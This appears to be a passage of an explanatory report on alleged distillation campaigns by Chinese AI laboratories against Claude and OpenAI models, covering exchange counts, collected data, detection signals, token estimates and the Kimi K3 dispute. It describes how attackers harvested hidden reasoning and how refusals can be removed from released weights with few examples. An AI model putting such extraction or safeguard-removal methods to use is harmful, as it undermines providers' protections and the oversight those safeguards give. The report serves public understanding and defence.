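Whether a distilled model has safeguards therefore depends largely on whether its developer wants them. Anthropic adds that the danger multiplies if the developer releases the weights, since anyone can then use the model outside any government's control. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals, sometimes with as few as 100 harmless examples, though this is true of open models in general, distilled or not. Distillation may make a model more capable, which makes a missing refusal more dangerous.

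## What the reported campaigns collected and how much it helped

American AI companies and security agencies have together accused six Chinese companies of distillation attacks, mostly aimed at reasoning, programming and acting as agents. The providers have records of the prompts and answers but not of any training that followed, so the two sides dispute how much the answers improved the accused companies' models.

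### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to three laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Skills it sought | Data it collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task | Step-by-step reasoning, grades, and rewritten questions on sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents that use tools or operate a computer, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Not itemised, apart from later attempts to obtain reasoning traces |
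| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools | Not itemised |

MiniMax was responsible for almost four fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

DeepSeek had Claude score answers against rubrics, so Claude acted as a reward model, which scores a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked Claude to rewrite questions about subjects such as dissidents and party leaders so that they would pass censorship. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek was using the teacher's writing ability to make a student behave differently from the teacher.

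Anthropic doesn't say what form Moonshot's and MiniMax's data took, though trajectories would be the obvious data to collect for coding and tool use. It says only that those running such campaigns generally want either good answers to train on or tens of thousands of different tasks for reinforcement learning.

Anthropic says it identified all three laboratories with high confidence, using network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The request data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is fairly specific evidence about who sent the prompts, but Anthropic has published only a summary, so outsiders can't check it.

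Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and the campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models quickly, so the switch fits a distillation campaign but doesn't prove one.

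### A smaller campaign for hidden reasoning

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to collect the normally hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw low-level activity on 1 July. It counted 16,000 prompts that fitted the pattern on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

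The 16,000 prompts are few compared with MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, but even a small number of full reasoning traces can be valuable, as Li and colleagues showed with the 4,618 they used in step two. However, we can't tell from the 16,000 figure how many of the prompts produced any hidden reasoning.

OpenAI says that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it's unclear whether all of it was related. Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI told Johnson's outlet, CyberScoop, that it was withholding further details "for security reasons".

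According to CNAS, Google has documented a single campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to collect reasoning, but hasn't explicitly said who sent them. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models.

### The agencies' list of teachers and students

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named. The agencies say that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

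They also list the skills that each company wanted. DeepSeek's list includes reasoning, agents, legal work, question answering and creative writing. Alibaba was interested in software engineering, customer service dialogue, and the creation of images and characters. StepFun wanted to improve the coding and agent functions of its Step 4 model.

The advisory says that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and GPT-4o to train the earlier Kimi K2. Some of these details are hard to accept as written, though the agencies may be relying on intelligence they can't publish.

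The dates given for DeepSeek conflict with the models' release dates, for example. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have helped to train the original R1, which came out in early 2025. DeepSeek updated V3 later that year, so the underlying claim may be right and only the dates wrong.

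Moonshot's list of teachers includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI released under a permissive licence, so training on its answers would normally count as authorised distillation. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to develop its own software. That may have broken Anthropic's rules, but it isn't distillation unless MiniMax also trained a model on the results.

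### What the providers can observe

A provider sees almost all of the first two steps of an attack, the prompts and the recorded answers, because both pass through its service. It doesn't see which answers the attacker discards or what the attacker collects from other providers. The third step, training the student, happens on the attacker's own computers, so outsiders have to infer it from the kind of data collected, the timing of new models and how those models behave.

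The reports therefore provide better evidence of what users asked than of what they did with the answers. An exchange about fixing a bug could become a training example or only help a programmer fix the bug. If some of the 13 million exchanges came from MiniMax's programmers doing their ordinary work, that number overstates the amount of training data.

Anthropic says it can tell distillation from ordinary use by looking at many prompts together. Its example is a prompt asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and provide conclusions with complete reasoning. Any customer might write that once, but in the campaigns, variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic lists the typical signs as many prompts concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structure, and content that closely matches what is most useful for training.

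A distiller who generates prompts from a few templates sends many repetitive prompts on one subject, but an honest business can produce a similar pattern. For example, a law firm might summarise 50,000 contracts with the same instruction. The firm wants to know what its contracts say, whereas a distiller wants the answers mainly as training data. The provider has to guess the customer's purpose from the content.

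The reports cover only what the providers noticed and chose to disclose, so CNAS thinks the true volume is probably far larger. A provider can miss some campaigns and also mistake ordinary use for distillation.

### The core of a strategy or a useful extra

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation "the critical core" of the six companies' model development, "not a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company can collect a lot of data it doesn't need, so the scale of the campaigns doesn't show how much the companies depended on them.

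CNAS similarly argues that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for companies in such a competitive market to run these campaigns if they got nothing from them. That is probably right, but the benefit needn't be large. At the earlier price of $40 per million output tokens, even 325 billion tokens would cost $13 million. CNAS says a training run for a leading model costs hundreds of millions, so a modest improvement could justify the cost of a campaign.

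CNAS also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who has said that Chinese AI companies must "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". CNAS takes this as a reference to distillation. American developers can buy expert-written data and reinforcement learning tasks from specialist firms, but the industry that supplies them is less developed in China, so Chinese developers might be getting such data from American models instead. This is a plausible reason for them to need distillation, but it doesn't show how much they gained.

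Nathan Lambert responded to Anthropic's report in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and were probably the work of a small team that most of the company's training staff didn't know about.

Lambert takes the other two campaigns, by Moonshot and MiniMax, more seriously. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, the two together collected about 150 to 400 billion tokens. He says this could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. His own team fine-tuned its open model, Olmo 3, on a set of 20 billion tokens, and he would consider ten times as much very reasonable.

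Even so, Lambert doesn't think distillation is crucial to how well Chinese laboratories do at post-training. Training on a given teacher's answers can unexpectedly make a student worse, so working out how to improve a student with them is itself a research problem. Reinforcement learning also needs the student's own attempts, and generating those takes most of the computing power. He sees the campaigns partly as a way around the chip shortage, because a laboratory that uses another company's model to write training data is in effect renting that company's computers.

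Both sides have an interest in how much distillation appears to help. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models and uses this to support export controls on chips. Lambert relies on synthetic data from other models to build his own. His conclusion also dates from February, so it doesn't account for the later accusations about Kimi K3.

### Comparing the numbers

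Lambert's estimate of tokens per exchange allows a comparison with two openly documented datasets, the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for its R1 students and Olmo 3's 20 billion:

| Campaign | Estimated tokens | Compared with the R1 students' data | Compared with Olmo 3's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 150,000 exchanges | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.3–0.9 times | 0.1–0.2 times |
| Moonshot, 3.4 million exchanges | 34–85 billion | 8–20 times | 2–4 times |
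| MiniMax, 13 million exchanges | 130–325 billion | 30–76 times | 7–16 times |

The three campaigns differ so much in size that statements about them as a group can be misleading. CNAS writes that even if the tokens were divided among the three companies, each share would exceed R1's fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". It uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 billion tokens for that set. An equal share of Lambert's total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is 8 to 21 times the size of the set, or about one order of magnitude larger. DeepSeek's actual share would be at most about 60% of the set's size.

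The estimates also depend heavily on which tokens are counted. An agent typically receives the whole history of its task again at every step. Suppose a programming task takes 50 exchanges and each adds 500 tokens of new text (these numbers are invented). The first exchange then contains 500 tokens and the last 25,000. The average is 12,750, which is within Lambert's range, but most of that is repetition. Thirteen million such exchanges would total 166 billion tokens, which is several times the size of Olmo 3's set. But they would come from only 260,000 tasks and contain 6.5 billion tokens of distinct text, about a third of the set's size. Some of that text would also be file contents and test results, which the teacher didn't write.

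If Lambert meant only the teacher's replies, the repetition doesn't matter, but 10,000 tokens would be a very long reply for a single step in a programming task. Anthropic hasn't published token counts that would settle this.

### Why more exchanges needn't mean more learning

Even an exact token count would leave the gain uncertain, because the gain also depends on the kind of data. Grades, for example, are short, but they can train a reward model that scores a student's attempts without further queries. Lambert considers such a use but thinks the access was too scattered for Claude to have graded answers live during a training run. Training on stored grades wouldn't require live access, so "negligible" may be too strong if grading made up much of the 150,000.

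A large number of exchanges can also produce very little training data. According to Lambert, most distillation uses a model to process and refine existing data, which takes many tokens to produce a few good ones. If a company uses a teacher to pick the best 10,000 of a million documents, the provider will count a million exchanges, even though the student never trains on the teacher's words.

How much the data helps also depends on what the student already knows. DeepSeek collected 150,000 exchanges, three times the number of answers Yan and colleagues used to train a capable base model to good results in competition maths, so it could have had plenty for one narrow skill. Moonshot and MiniMax collected enough for broader training, but some of it may have covered what their models could already do.

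According to CNAS, settling how much the distilled data helped would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the data and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and each run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The accused companies could come closest to running this experiment, for example by comparing smaller models trained with and without the teacher's answers.

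It is hard to tell from the finished models how much distillation helped. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and programming tests than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, since programming skills may be easier to extract. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese developers had spent their limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

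### Kimi K3 and the replies

The dispute escalated in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of large-scale distillation of American models, including Fable. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts called the accusations "political" and "reckless". They pointed to the lack of published evidence and argued that copyright doesn't protect a model's outputs.

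Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

The reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, because pretraining and most of the later training must have come earlier. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Two weeks could be enough to collect some answers and add them to a final round of fine-tuning, and if Anthropic's account of MiniMax is right, a laboratory can redirect its queries to a new model within a day. K3 could also have learned from older American models, as the agencies allege. But the 16,000 prompts that OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July came after K3's launch, so any answers could only have helped a later model.

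*On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents*, an outside assessment, calls K3 "somewhat distilled" and puts it about six months behind the best closed models. It judges K3 to be closer to those models in post-training than in pretraining. Distillation that helped mostly with post-training would produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of chips for pretraining.

The Chinese government rejected the accusations twice. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations lacked any actual evidence and did not account for the short interval between the American and Chinese releases. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

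After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral method for models to learn from one another and accused the United States of double standards and trying to preserve a monopoly on computing power. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, according to *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026).

American developers do train on Chinese models, but the charge of double standards is only a partial answer to the accusation. The ministry itself says that China's open models are available to companies worldwide, including American ones, so distilling them is generally authorised. The charge is stronger against American companies that distil each other's closed models, as Musk partly admitted xAI had done with OpenAI's technology.

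The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that Beijing's reply to the advisory didn't address any of the allegations about individual companies. A detailed rebuttal would need evidence of where a model's fine-tuning data came from, which only the company that trained the model can provide.
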